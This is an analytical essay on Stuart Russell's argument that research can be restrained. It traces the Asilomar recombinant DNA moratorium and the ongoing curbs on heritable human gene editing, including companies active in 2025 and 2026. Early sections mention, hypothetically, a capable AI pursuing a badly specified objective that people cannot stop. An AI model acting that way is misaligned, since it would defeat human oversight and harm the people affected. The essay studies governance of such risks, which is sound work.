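# Stuart Russell's answer to the claim that AI research cannot be controlled

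## What is the objection, and what does Russell reply?

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he argues that it is a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed objective set by engineers. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave out something important, and people may be unable to stop a capable enough machine from pursuing it. Russell proposes building machines that start out unsure of what people want and learn it from people's choices.

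In Chapter 6, Russell goes through the replies he has heard to this warning. Some critics deny that there is a problem. Others accept the problem but still argue for doing nothing, which Russell calls "deflection". The first deflection he discusses is headed "You can't control research" (pages 154 to 156). The argument is that AI may well be dangerous, but nobody can stop people from working on it, so there is no point in trying to do anything.

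Russell's answer runs to about two pages, mostly about genetics. He names his opponents in the neighboring passages (the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg), but here he quotes nobody who holds the objection and only calls it a common answer. His three endnotes all cite statements by biologists. Readers therefore have no original text to check his version against. The objection can mean several things, so it matters which of them he has answered. He also left the passage out of *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the article he adapted from the chapter for the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

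### Gorillas, King Midas and the words for limits

Russell's reply depends on a distinction in chapter 5 of *Human Compatible* between the *gorilla problem* and the *King Midas problem*. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep control over machines more intelligent than themselves. Russell points out that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them (p. 132). The King Midas problem is the danger of giving a machine an objective that leaves out something people care about (p. 137). Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, but this included his food and family, and he starved. Russell's modern example is a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives tumors to every living person because that is the quickest way to run the drug trials.

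These two descriptions of the danger suggest different remedies. If the danger is simply that the machine is smarter than its makers, the obvious remedy is not to build it. But research can continue if the danger is a faulty objective, because the obvious remedy is then to change how machines get their objectives.

The word "control" also covers at least three things. A *ban* forbids a kind of research or use indefinitely. Russell mentions a fictional one on page 135, the commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. A *moratorium* is a voluntary or legal halt meant to last until a set date or until stated conditions are met. *Steering* means rules, such as laboratory safety rules, that shape which experiments people do and how they do them while the field continues. The claim that a permanent worldwide ban would fail is much easier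 to believe than the claim that safety rules would, and people who say that research is beyond control usually don't specify which kind of control they mean.

### The reply

Russell first objects to a "mental leap" in which a researcher hears a mention of risk as a plan to ban the researcher's own work. A fair example is *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) summarizes Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk's position as the view that these machines are an existential threat and "must be stopped". In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) pointed to the $10 million that Musk had by then put into research on keeping AI beneficial, which suggests that he was not trying to stop the field.

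On page 155 of *Human Compatible*, Russell says that most recent warnings concern the King Midas problem, and that people who worry about it generally ask for more attention to design, not for limits on research. He compares them to an engineer who worries that a nuclear reactor's containment might fail and wants better containment, which nobody takes as an attempt to ban nuclear physics. He adds that solving the King Midas problem would also solve the gorilla problem, because a machine that pursues what people actually want never comes into conflict with them. However, he tends to agree that someone who thinks only in terms of the gorilla problem, and wants to solve it by preventing superintelligent AI, would need some kind of constraint on research.

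Russell had held this position for years. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports that in a comment in the online discussion of Lanier's essay, he dismissed the fear that people who raise AI risk will call for regulation of basic research. He thought such regulation would be unworkable and, given how much good AI might do, misguided. Russell and Tegmark likewise wrote that the aim was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue.

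Russell does defend a ban in that 2015 article. He and his co-author side with the thousands of AI researchers who had signed an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. They compare the signers to the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and say those bans did not keep biology and chemistry from flourishing. The ban they support would forbid one use of AI and leave research alone. Russell's claim is that the people worried about badly specified objectives are mostly not asking anyone to stop doing AI research, not that nobody who warns about AI wants to forbid anything.

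Russell also replies that scientists have cut off research before, and he gives two examples from genetics. The first is recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from one organism into another. On page 155 of *Human Compatible*, he recounts how worry about it in the early 1970s led first to a moratorium and then to safety guidelines that matched the precautions to the hazard and ruled out a few classes of experiment. The second is germline editing, also called heritable genome editing, which means changing the genome of eggs, sperm or embryos so that a resulting child can pass the change on. He cites the refusal of the US National Institutes of Health since 2000 to approve funding for such work, legal prohibitions in more than fifty countries, and the outcry when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited human embryos, at least two of which led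 to live births. Russell describes the moratorium, the guidelines and the prohibitions all as "cutting off research", but the phrase fits the guidelines rather badly because they mostly steered research instead of stopping it.

Russell then qualifies his reply. "The lesson of this debate for AI is mixed," he writes on page 156. It shows that people can hold back from a line of research with huge potential. He judges the consensus against germline editing "almost completely successful up to now", and he says that the work has not gone underground or moved to countries without rules. But germline editing is easy to police because it is one identifiable procedure, is a specific application of a much wider body of knowledge about genetics, requires special equipment and human subjects, and belongs to reproductive medicine, which regulators already watch closely. In his view, general-purpose AI,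 meaning AI that could do the whole range of things people use intelligence for, has none of these features. As of 2019, nobody had come up with a plausible form for a regulation to curtail AI research.

### Does this contradict chapter 5?

Russell raises a blunter version of the doubt before page 156, on pages 135 and 136 of *Human Compatible*. There he considers what to do if people had nothing to go on but a fear of smarter machines. The only plausible response, he says, would be to try to ban the development and deployment of general-purpose, human-level AI. He recoils from this, as he thinks most AI researchers would, and then gives reasons to think a ban would not work anyway.

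The first reason is money. Russell puts the economic value of human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars. An endnote to chapter 3 gives $9,400 trillion if the extra growth phases in over ten years and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty. He expects governments and corporations to pursue that much money whatever philosophers say. The other reasons concern enforcement. Progress on general-purpose AI happens mainly on whiteboards, as people pose and solve mathematical problems, and nobody knows in advance which ideas and equations a ban should cover. Much of it also comes from research on harmless applications such as game playing, medical diagnosis or travel planning, which often produces techniques that turn out to be general. Russell concludes that if ending progress in AI is the only way to solve the gorilla problem, "it isn't going to be solved." On page 144 he repeats that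 a retreat from AI research is unlikely to happen and very difficult to bring about.

In chapter 5, Russell argues that a ban on general-purpose AI would fail, and in chapter 6 he describes people successfully refraining from research. These positions are mostly consistent, because the successes in chapter 6 are all in biology. When he returns to AI, he contrasts it with germline editing, using nearly the same reasons he gave in chapter 5. Germline editing is easy to identify, but nobody can say which AI ideas to forbid. It is also just one application of a general science, while in AI, work on applications contributes to the general science itself. And AI research, as he describes it, is done on whiteboards rather than in laboratories with human subjects.

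The chapters conflict on one point, the argument from money. In chapter 5, Russell's first reason to expect that AI research will not stop is the amount of money at stake. In chapter 6, he uses germline editing to show that people can forgo something with huge potential. If so, a large prize alone does not make a field unstoppable, and the argument has to rest on the enforcement problems. Russell could answer that the sums are not comparable, but he gives no figure for germline editing, so it is hard to say how much of the argument from money still holds.

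### Three claims under one heading

Much of the difficulty goes away if "You can't control research" is split into three claims.

- (a) Nobody can control research, in any field.
- (b) Nobody can stop AI research in particular.
- (c) So nobody can do anything about the risk from AI.

Claim (a) is a universal generalization, so a single counterexample refutes it, even one that does not resemble AI. If biologists held back, even once and briefly, from experiments they were able and eager to do, then (a) is false. It is the only claim that the biology example decisively refutes, provided the history is as Russell tells it.

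The same history does very little to answer (b), and Russell hardly claims that it does. He grants most of (b) in chapter 5 and again in the "mixed" paragraph. But he calls ending progress toward general-purpose AI "very unlikely" and "very difficult", not impossible, and he doesn't say this about every possible limit. On page 162 of *Human Compatible*, he recalls a 2018 workshop at his Berkeley center, where the question was what to do if superintelligent AI were certain to arrive within a decade. His answer was to persuade developers to hold off on general-purpose agents, which choose their own actions in the world, and to build an "Oracle", a system that only answers questions. He thought developers might agree because an Oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars. This proposal is close to a voluntary moratorium on one kind of system, even though Russell thinks a general ban is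 hopeless.

Claim (c) is the one that matters in practice, and it follows from (b) only if stopping research is the only way to reduce the risk. Russell accepts the inference if that premise holds, since he says the gorilla problem "isn't going to be solved" if a ban is the only way. But he rejects the premise. The risk he has in mind comes from how engineers specify objectives, and they could specify them differently while research continues.

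It seems right that (c) is a non sequitur, but (c) could still be true. To show that it is false, Russell needs the design remedy to work, which in 2019 was a hope. He says in *Human Compatible* that researchers are a long way from proving the kind of safety theorem he wants for really intelligent machines (p. 188), and that he has no implementable recommendation to offer a government that wants to keep AI under control (p. 251). He expects regulation to make sense after the science exists, with software having to conform to safe design templates before anyone can sell it or connect it to the internet.

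A safe design protects people only if developers use it, so some of the enforcement problem in (b) returns in a milder form, since everyone must be made to build the safe kind of machine. Russell acknowledges on page 253 that criminals and rogue states would try to get around the rules, but replies that people often get around the laws against murder too, which is no reason to do without them. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect enforcement, but it is less reassuring if a single violation could be catastrophic, and Russell admits that misuse leaves "a very serious policing problem".

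### How the hedge gets lost

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the book in January 2020, and his *Book Review* shows how easy it is to conflate the three claims. Alexander calls chapter 6 the highlight and admires how Russell refutes clever arguments with plain common sense. One of his examples is the passage on research. In Alexander's summary, some expert says that nobody can control research anyway, and Russell "brings up various obvious examples of people ...", such as the ethical agreements on the use of gene editing. The summary leaves out the word "mixed" and the reasons why AI might be harder to hold back than gene editing.

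This is one sentence in a long review. Alexander calls Russell's argument "proving too much", which means showing that an argument must be faulty because it would also establish something plainly untrue. That correctly describes the case against (a), because if nobody could control any research, the agreements on gene editing could not exist. But someone who knew the passage only from the review would probably think that Russell had also answered (b), and that he expects the same kind of agreement to work for AI research. Russell gives his reasons for doubting that it would on pages 136 and 156.

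## What was stopped at Asilomar, and for how long?

Russell's first example of scientific restraint is the pause in recombinant DNA work in the 1970s. Biologists did stop some of this work, but much less than most retellings suggest, and the pause began before the Asilomar meeting.

### From a phone call to a moratorium

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz wondered whether the virus's DNA would also multiply inside bacteria. She described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on June 28 an instructor there, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an escaped culture might carry a tumor virus's genes into people. Berg consulted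 other colleagues and dropped the experiment. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, when it wrote its rules on this work.

In January 1973 Berg chaired a first meeting at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, about the hazards of working with tumor viruses. That June, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer described methods for combining DNA from any two organisms. People at the conference were excited, then uneasy, and they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee to look into the risks. Their letter appeared in *Science* in September, when nobody had yet asked for a halt to the research.

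The request for a halt came on July 26, 1974, from the committee that the Academy set up under Berg. In a one-page letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- Type 1: building new plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria carry and copy) that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have.
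- Type 2: joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The committee also asked biologists not to put animal DNA into bacteria "lightly", which was a request for care rather than a deferral. Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts three types of delayed experiment in her case study, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). In its letter, the committee asked biologists to defer only two, and did not ask them to stop any other recombinant DNA research.

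Berg's committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. It proposed a moratorium in the strict sense, which would end once somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. It also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year to discuss these conditions.

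### What the 1975 meeting changed

The meeting ran from February 24 to 27, 1975, again at Asilomar. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, puts attendance at 155, including 21 people from the news media. The meeting's main purpose was to decide whether to end the pause. Participants argued over a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. The overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could go ahead with suitable precautions. Within about a day, the new NIH committee met and adopted the draft as interim rules for federally funded research.

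The moratorium came before the 1975 meeting, which replaced it with safety rules. Russell mistakenly treats the moratorium as the meeting's first result. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* also gets the history wrong, dating the moratorium to the Gordon conference of 1973 and describing the scientists at Asilomar as endorsing it. Russell's error matters to his argument because a meeting where scientists agreed to stop research would be a much stronger precedent than one where they agreed to resume it.

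The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) makes it possible to trace what became of each kind of experiment.

| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Statement of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin genes | Put off, if the bacteria lacked them | Still put off |
| New antibiotic resistance | Put off | Allowed; strict containment for human pathogens |
| DNA from animal viruses | Put off | Allowed in moderate-risk laboratories, mostly with weakened bacteria |
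| DNA from mammals and birds | Proceed with care | Allowed in moderate-risk laboratories with weakened bacteria |
| DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Not singled out | Put off |
| Cultures over 10 liters that could make harmful products | Not mentioned | Put off |

The general halt lasted seven months. Some experiments had to wait longer because the rules called for weakened bacteria and plasmids that biologists were still developing. The 1974 letter had only urged care with mammal DNA, but the 1975 statement made it harder to work with.

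### How the rules worked

On June 23, 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on the Asilomar scheme. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains the two scales they used. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. P3 laboratories kept air pressure low so that air flowed in and not out. Biological containment meant using organisms that would die if they escaped. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 strains were altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside. EK3 strains were EK2 strains that researchers had tested for safety by feeding them to animals.

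Every permitted experiment got a level for physical containment and another for biological containment, and a short list of experiments stayed forbidden. The levels followed the Asilomar statement's principles that containment should match the estimated risk and that better biological barriers could justify looser physical ones.

Suppose a biologist wants to copy the rat gene for insulin in bacteria. The Asilomar scheme handles this in steps.

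1. Is it on the list of experiments to put off? No, because a rat is not a dangerous pathogen and insulin is not a toxin gene.
2. Where does the DNA come from? A warm-blooded animal, whose DNA is more likely than a frog's to contain hidden viruses that could harm people.
3. The biologist therefore needs a moderate-risk laboratory, with gloves, safety cabinets, restricted entry and negative air pressure, and also a plasmid and bacterium that demonstrably grow poorly outside it. For a frog gene, a low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria available would do.
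4. Once the biologist has purified the gene, knows what it does and can judge it non-toxic, the work can move to a low-risk laboratory with ordinary bacteria.

Under the NIH guidelines, the director of NIH also had to certify the plasmid, on the advice of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and a biosafety committee at the biologist's institution oversaw the work.

The penalty for ignoring the guidelines was loss of funding. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, and other federal agencies adopted the same guidelines. Private companies were not bound by them. Bernard Talbot of NIH counts 16 bills on the subject in Congress in 1977 alone, none of which reached the floor of either house (*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, 1983). In 1980 NIH added a procedure that let companies submit to the rules voluntarily,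 and many did.

The rules soon got looser. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It then revised the guidelines about every three months. Grace writes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

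### Did biologists obey?

Nobody has found a violation of the 1974 moratorium. The physician Robert Cook-Deegan knew of none when he reviewed the history for a federal bioethics commission in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), and Grace also concludes that everyone complied. This evidence is good but not perfect, because nobody was inspecting laboratories, and the best-known breach of the later rules became public only through a reporter.

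That breach involved the rat insulin gene, which several groups were racing to copy, including one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and one at Harvard. In January 1977 the NIH advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid called pBR322, which was easier to use than the older ones. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, heard the news through a chain of phone calls and started work without realizing that the NIH director still had to certify the plasmid. He and his colleagues learned of the problem on February 4, but they kept growing and examining the bacteria they already had until at least March 3. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. The group reported that it then repeated the experiment with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April. It announced its success in May without mentioning the first attempt.

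*Science* broke the story on September 30, 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they noticed their mistake. The dates don't support this claim. In a December 1995 patent ruling, which Cook-Deegan reprints, a federal judge went further and found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after February 4, had kept the DNA itself, and had published data from the forbidden plasmid as if they came from the permitted one. The university appealed, so these findings should not be treated as final. But the university's safety committee had already told NIH that there was "no satisfactory explanation" for continuing after February 4.

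The investigations at UCSF and NIH ended in "no further action", though the researchers had to face a Senate hearing in November. A deputy director of NIH had heard about the plasmid by phone in March, and he and the head of the laboratory had decided against a formal report. Tests later showed that pBR322, which the group had used in the breach, was safer than the plasmid they had to switch to.

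Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, was punished more severely. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, after telling both that he would not use any. His university's review board had not approved the treatment, and it rejected his proposal the day after he finished with the second patient. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach the report on his misconduct to new applications for this kind of work. His more serious offense was breaking the rules on human subjects, but he had also deliberately broken the DNA guidelines.

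A third case, at Harvard, was a paperwork problem. Charles Thomas, who thought the dangers "imaginary", had no formal agreement on file at NIH. Investigators found that he had followed the safety rules, but he lost five months of recombinant DNA work during the inquiry.

This is a good record for a set of rules with almost no enforcement. Both real breaches came after 1976, though, when there were famous genes to copy, patients to treat and companies to sell to. UCSF's researchers were talking to two drug companies within days of isolating the insulin gene. In 1974 the technique had no practical application yet, so researchers gave up much less by holding back.

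### Why restraint was feasible

Grace lists the size of the field and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to matter. The field was small enough for its leaders to speak for it. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had together done the first gene-splicing experiments in bacteria, both signed the 1974 letter, and seven months later the organizers could fit much of the field into the chapel at Asilomar. Boyer's methods had made the technique easy, so researchers held back mostly because they knew one another and got their money from the same place.

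They also had a reason to regulate themselves, because many of them feared that the government would do it otherwise. And they were not giving up much. They knew when they would meet to reconsider, and at the meeting they found something close to a technical fix, in the form of bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The participants expected these to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Somebody who wanted to do a risky experiment could therefore work on making it safe instead of abandoning it. (Grace notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than people believed, so they would have protected the public less than expected if the danger had been real.)

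It is not clear that the biologists would have gone along without the short wait or the prospect of a fix. Grace thinks their smaller successes are little evidence of whether they could have paused the field indefinitely if the experiments had looked too dangerous to do at all. Many of them wanted to get on with their work and believed that science should not be constrained. Cook-Deegan suspects that there would have been more breaches if the guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible.

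### Was the pause a mistake?

James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon came to think the moratorium was a mistake. At the end of the Asilomar meeting he voted against the organizers' statement, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Later evidence supported the skeptics. Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones with no demonstrated hazard, and Grace concludes that the dangers were almost non-existent.

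One reply is that even a small chance of a new epidemic can justify a seven-month delay. The 1974 letter never claimed that disaster was probable. Whether its signers should have known better is still disputed, and Grace finds no strong argument for safety that they should have seen at the time. The other reply is that Russell's argument depends only on biologists having believed that the danger might be real and having held back for that reason, which they did.

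But the objection also weakens the precedent in another way. The rules lasted partly because NIH could keep relaxing them as reassuring evidence came in. Nobody found out how biologists would have behaved if the evidence had pointed to greater danger and the rules had needed to get stricter every year while the rewards grew.

Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study how societies govern science, object to Asilomar as a model for making such decisions. They argue that the scientists narrowed a broad public question to one of laboratory safety and then kept the decision to themselves. Much of the record supports them. Apart from the press, most attendees were doing or planning the research or were experts on its hazards. The organizers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, and Grace reports that they acted partly because of the threat of outside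 regulation.

The best reply is that the decision did not stay with the scientists for long. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It referred the question to a board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. NIH also broadened its advisory committee, which had started with 14 scientists. From 1978 the committee had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

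This answers the criticism of who decided better than the criticism of what they decided, because the Cambridge board was still judging whether the research was safe. In 1980 the heads of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations in the United States complained to President Jimmy Carter that no government body was dealing with the fundamental ethical questions of genetic engineering. Neither criticism matters much to Russell's argument, since research that scientists control is still controlled. They matter more to anyone who wants to copy the model, because the scientists who held back from the research were also the people who most wanted to resume it.

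Asilomar gives Russell a counterexample to the claim that nobody can control research. Biologists stopped two types of experiment for seven months, though no law required it, and then accepted rules that shaped their work for decades. The field as a whole continued, and they had only meant to stop a short list of experiments.

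## Has the ban on gene-edited babies held?

The restraint on gene-editing babies, Russell's second example, has lasted much longer than the seven-month moratorium on recombinant DNA research. His 2019 claims that the consensus had almost completely succeeded and that the work had not gone underground or abroad have held up fairly well. As of early December 2026, the only publicly known gene-edited children are three born from one Chinese scientist's experiments. But for most of this period hardly any company was trying to produce a gene-edited child, whereas several have said since 2025 that they might.

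### Editing an embryo and starting a pregnancy

Russell's claim is about using edited embryos to start pregnancies. Many countries treat this very differently from research in which biologists edit an embryo, study it in a dish for a few days and never transfer it to a uterus.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. The table combines these counts with the breakdown in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, a press statement from the Center for Genetics and Society, the advocacy group where two of the paper's authors worked.

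| Policy | Editing embryos in the laboratory | Starting a pregnancy with one |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits | 23 (4 with exceptions) | 75 (5 with exceptions) |
| Explicitly permits | 11 | 0 |
| Silent or unclear | 62 | 21 |

The survey counts guidelines and codes as well as laws, so its count of 75 countries is compatible with Russell's "more than fifty" countries with legal prohibitions, but not directly comparable. The other 31 of the 106 countries have no clear prohibition on starting a pregnancy. Of these, 21 are in the table and ten have no relevant policy.

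### The rules

Russell is wrong that national bans on germline editing followed NIH's refusal to fund it, which he dates to 2000. Germany outlawed changes to the human germline in 1990, and the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine, opened for signature in 1997. According to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024), the treaty prohibits heritable editing and most European Union countries have ratified it. Russell's date for NIH also looks too late, because its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was already declining to consider such proposals in the mid-1980s.

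Many countries banned germline editing before anyone could do it well, and this order matters because it is easier to pass a law against something that nobody is yet selling. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which made precise changes much easier, dates from 2012. By 2014, when *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* surveyed 39 countries, 25 of them already had bans in legislation and four more had bans in guidelines.

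NIH's refusal only withholds money. Congress has separately barred federal funds for three decades for most research that creates or destroys human embryos. Neither restriction binds a company with private investors. Companies in the United States are instead stopped by a rider, a paragraph of about a hundred words that Congress attaches each year to the bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

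Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. The rider, as worded in the House's bill for fiscal year 2027, forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. Any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never start and the trial cannot go ahead.

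Congress has renewed the rider for about ten years, though it once came close to dropping it. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, took the rider out of the draft bill. Roll Call's *lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Representative Robert Aderholt, after whom the rider is often named, offered an amendment to restore it. Nita Lowey, another Democrat, complained that the rider blocked every application regardless of merit, but she and Bishop both accepted the amendment. Bishop had come to see the rider as a safeguard until the committees in charge of health policy took up the question.

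Those committees have not replaced the rider with a permanent law, so the US prohibition is technically still a moratorium that expires unless Congress renews it. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the House passed its 2027 bill, including the rider, on June 4, 2026. But the two chambers have not finished the year's spending bills. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that a stopgap law runs out on December 11 and that senators expect another one to last until February or March. Stopgap laws normally carry over the existing conditions on spending, so the rider will probably stay in force through the winter.

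If the ban lapsed, the FDA could review applications to create gene-edited babies, but the practice would not immediately become legal because the agency could still reject every application.

Private licenses also restrict germline editing. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer editing methods, told Undark that its written licenses forbid any use for human germline modification (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*). But nonprofit institutions don't need a written license for internal research.

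### From the first summit to the third child

The consensus Russell describes was mainly an agreement to wait. The organizers of an international summit on gene editing, held in Washington in December 2015, said it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in the clinic until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society about the proposed use. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a 2018 review of statements by expert bodies, found that most of them opposed heritable editing "at the current time".

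He Jiankui broke the ban. In November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong, he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to make the children resistant to HIV, which their father carried. In December 2019, after Russell's book had come out, a Chinese court found him guilty of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. The court also revealed that there was a third child. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* puts his fine at three million yuan, then about $430,000.

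The case counts both for and against Russell. Condemnation was nearly universal and He Jiankui was punished, as should happen when someone breaks a working ban. But he worked in secret, and the public learned of the twins only after their birth. An edited child looks like any other, and nobody inspects fertility clinics worldwide for edited embryos. Russell could say in 2019 only that no other birth had become public, and nobody can say more than that today.

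The summit's organizers condemned the experiment too, but they thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward clinical trials. Others wanted a firmer halt, and in March 2019 a group that included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the scientists behind CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Paul Berg, who had led the request for a pause in 1974, also signed. The signatories suggested that the moratorium last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself, and said they did not want a permanent ban. As *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes, they supported continued work on embryos in the laboratory.

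Governments never adopted a global moratorium. In 2023 the organizers of a third summit, in London, still found that nobody had shown the technique to be safe and effective and that the public debate was unfinished. In May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, and estimated that research into the risks would take "much more than a decade". This is a longer halt than experts proposed in 2019, so there is little sign that the consensus is collapsing. But the new call probably also means that these bodies think somebody is about to start using the technique.

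### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist, spent six years working on embryo editing, much of that time at Oregon Health & Science University. He told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone trying to bring it into clinical use until 2025, when suddenly more than one company was doing so.

- Manhattan Genomics, first called Manhattan Project, was the first company to announce publicly that it would pursue gene-edited babies, as NPR (2025) reported. It argued for revising the US rider. It closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a "co-founder conflict".
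- Origin Genomics is Tie's next company, in New York. It promises to work only in the United States and within the law. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, writes that it aims to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.
- Preventive says it wants to find out whether embryo editing can be done safely to prevent serious disease. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is an investor. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that it was considering experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.
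- Bootstrap Bio advertises genes for height and intelligence. A co-founder said it was considering trials of gene editing in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras, though these would be on adults.

None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy. But Russell's second statement, that the work had not moved to countries without rules, needs an update, because people in the field now talk openly about moving it. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought a well-funded team could "probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months. His estimate may be a sales pitch; Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said the same month that the technology was three to five years from being ready.

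In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University published a preprint on base editing in human embryos. Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell's repair sometimes deletes DNA or loses a whole chromosome. Base editing changes single letters without cutting both strands. Egli's team edited embryos at the one-cell stage, at sites linked to cholesterol and to the fetal form of hemoglobin, and found no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities. Moran, in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*, describes avoiding chromosome damage as the main advance.

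Two problems remained. The embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. Most of the edited embryos were also mosaics, whose cells did not all carry the same changes. Mosaicism is a serious obstacle because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may look fine when others do not. The team calls clinical use premature.

The experiment was legal and did not lead to a pregnancy, but Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that it may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" that limited embryo editing in US academic laboratories. Any such agreement was loose, since Mikhalchenko had been doing this kind of research in Oregon for years. The funding is more significant, because NIH's refusal to pay for this research restrains it less when a company will pay. Egli's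 team got some of its support from Genomic Prediction, which tests embryos for fertility patients.

### Did the rules do the work?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still deny that it shows much restraint, arguing that people avoided making gene-edited babies because the technique was dangerous and hardly anyone needed it.

The argument from low demand is strong for medical uses. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already use in vitro fertilization, test the embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing offers something new only when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year fit this description, and that even this was probably too high. The numbers are larger elsewhere, with perhaps 200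 couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassemia and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. These are still small markets for a technology with such legal and medical risks.

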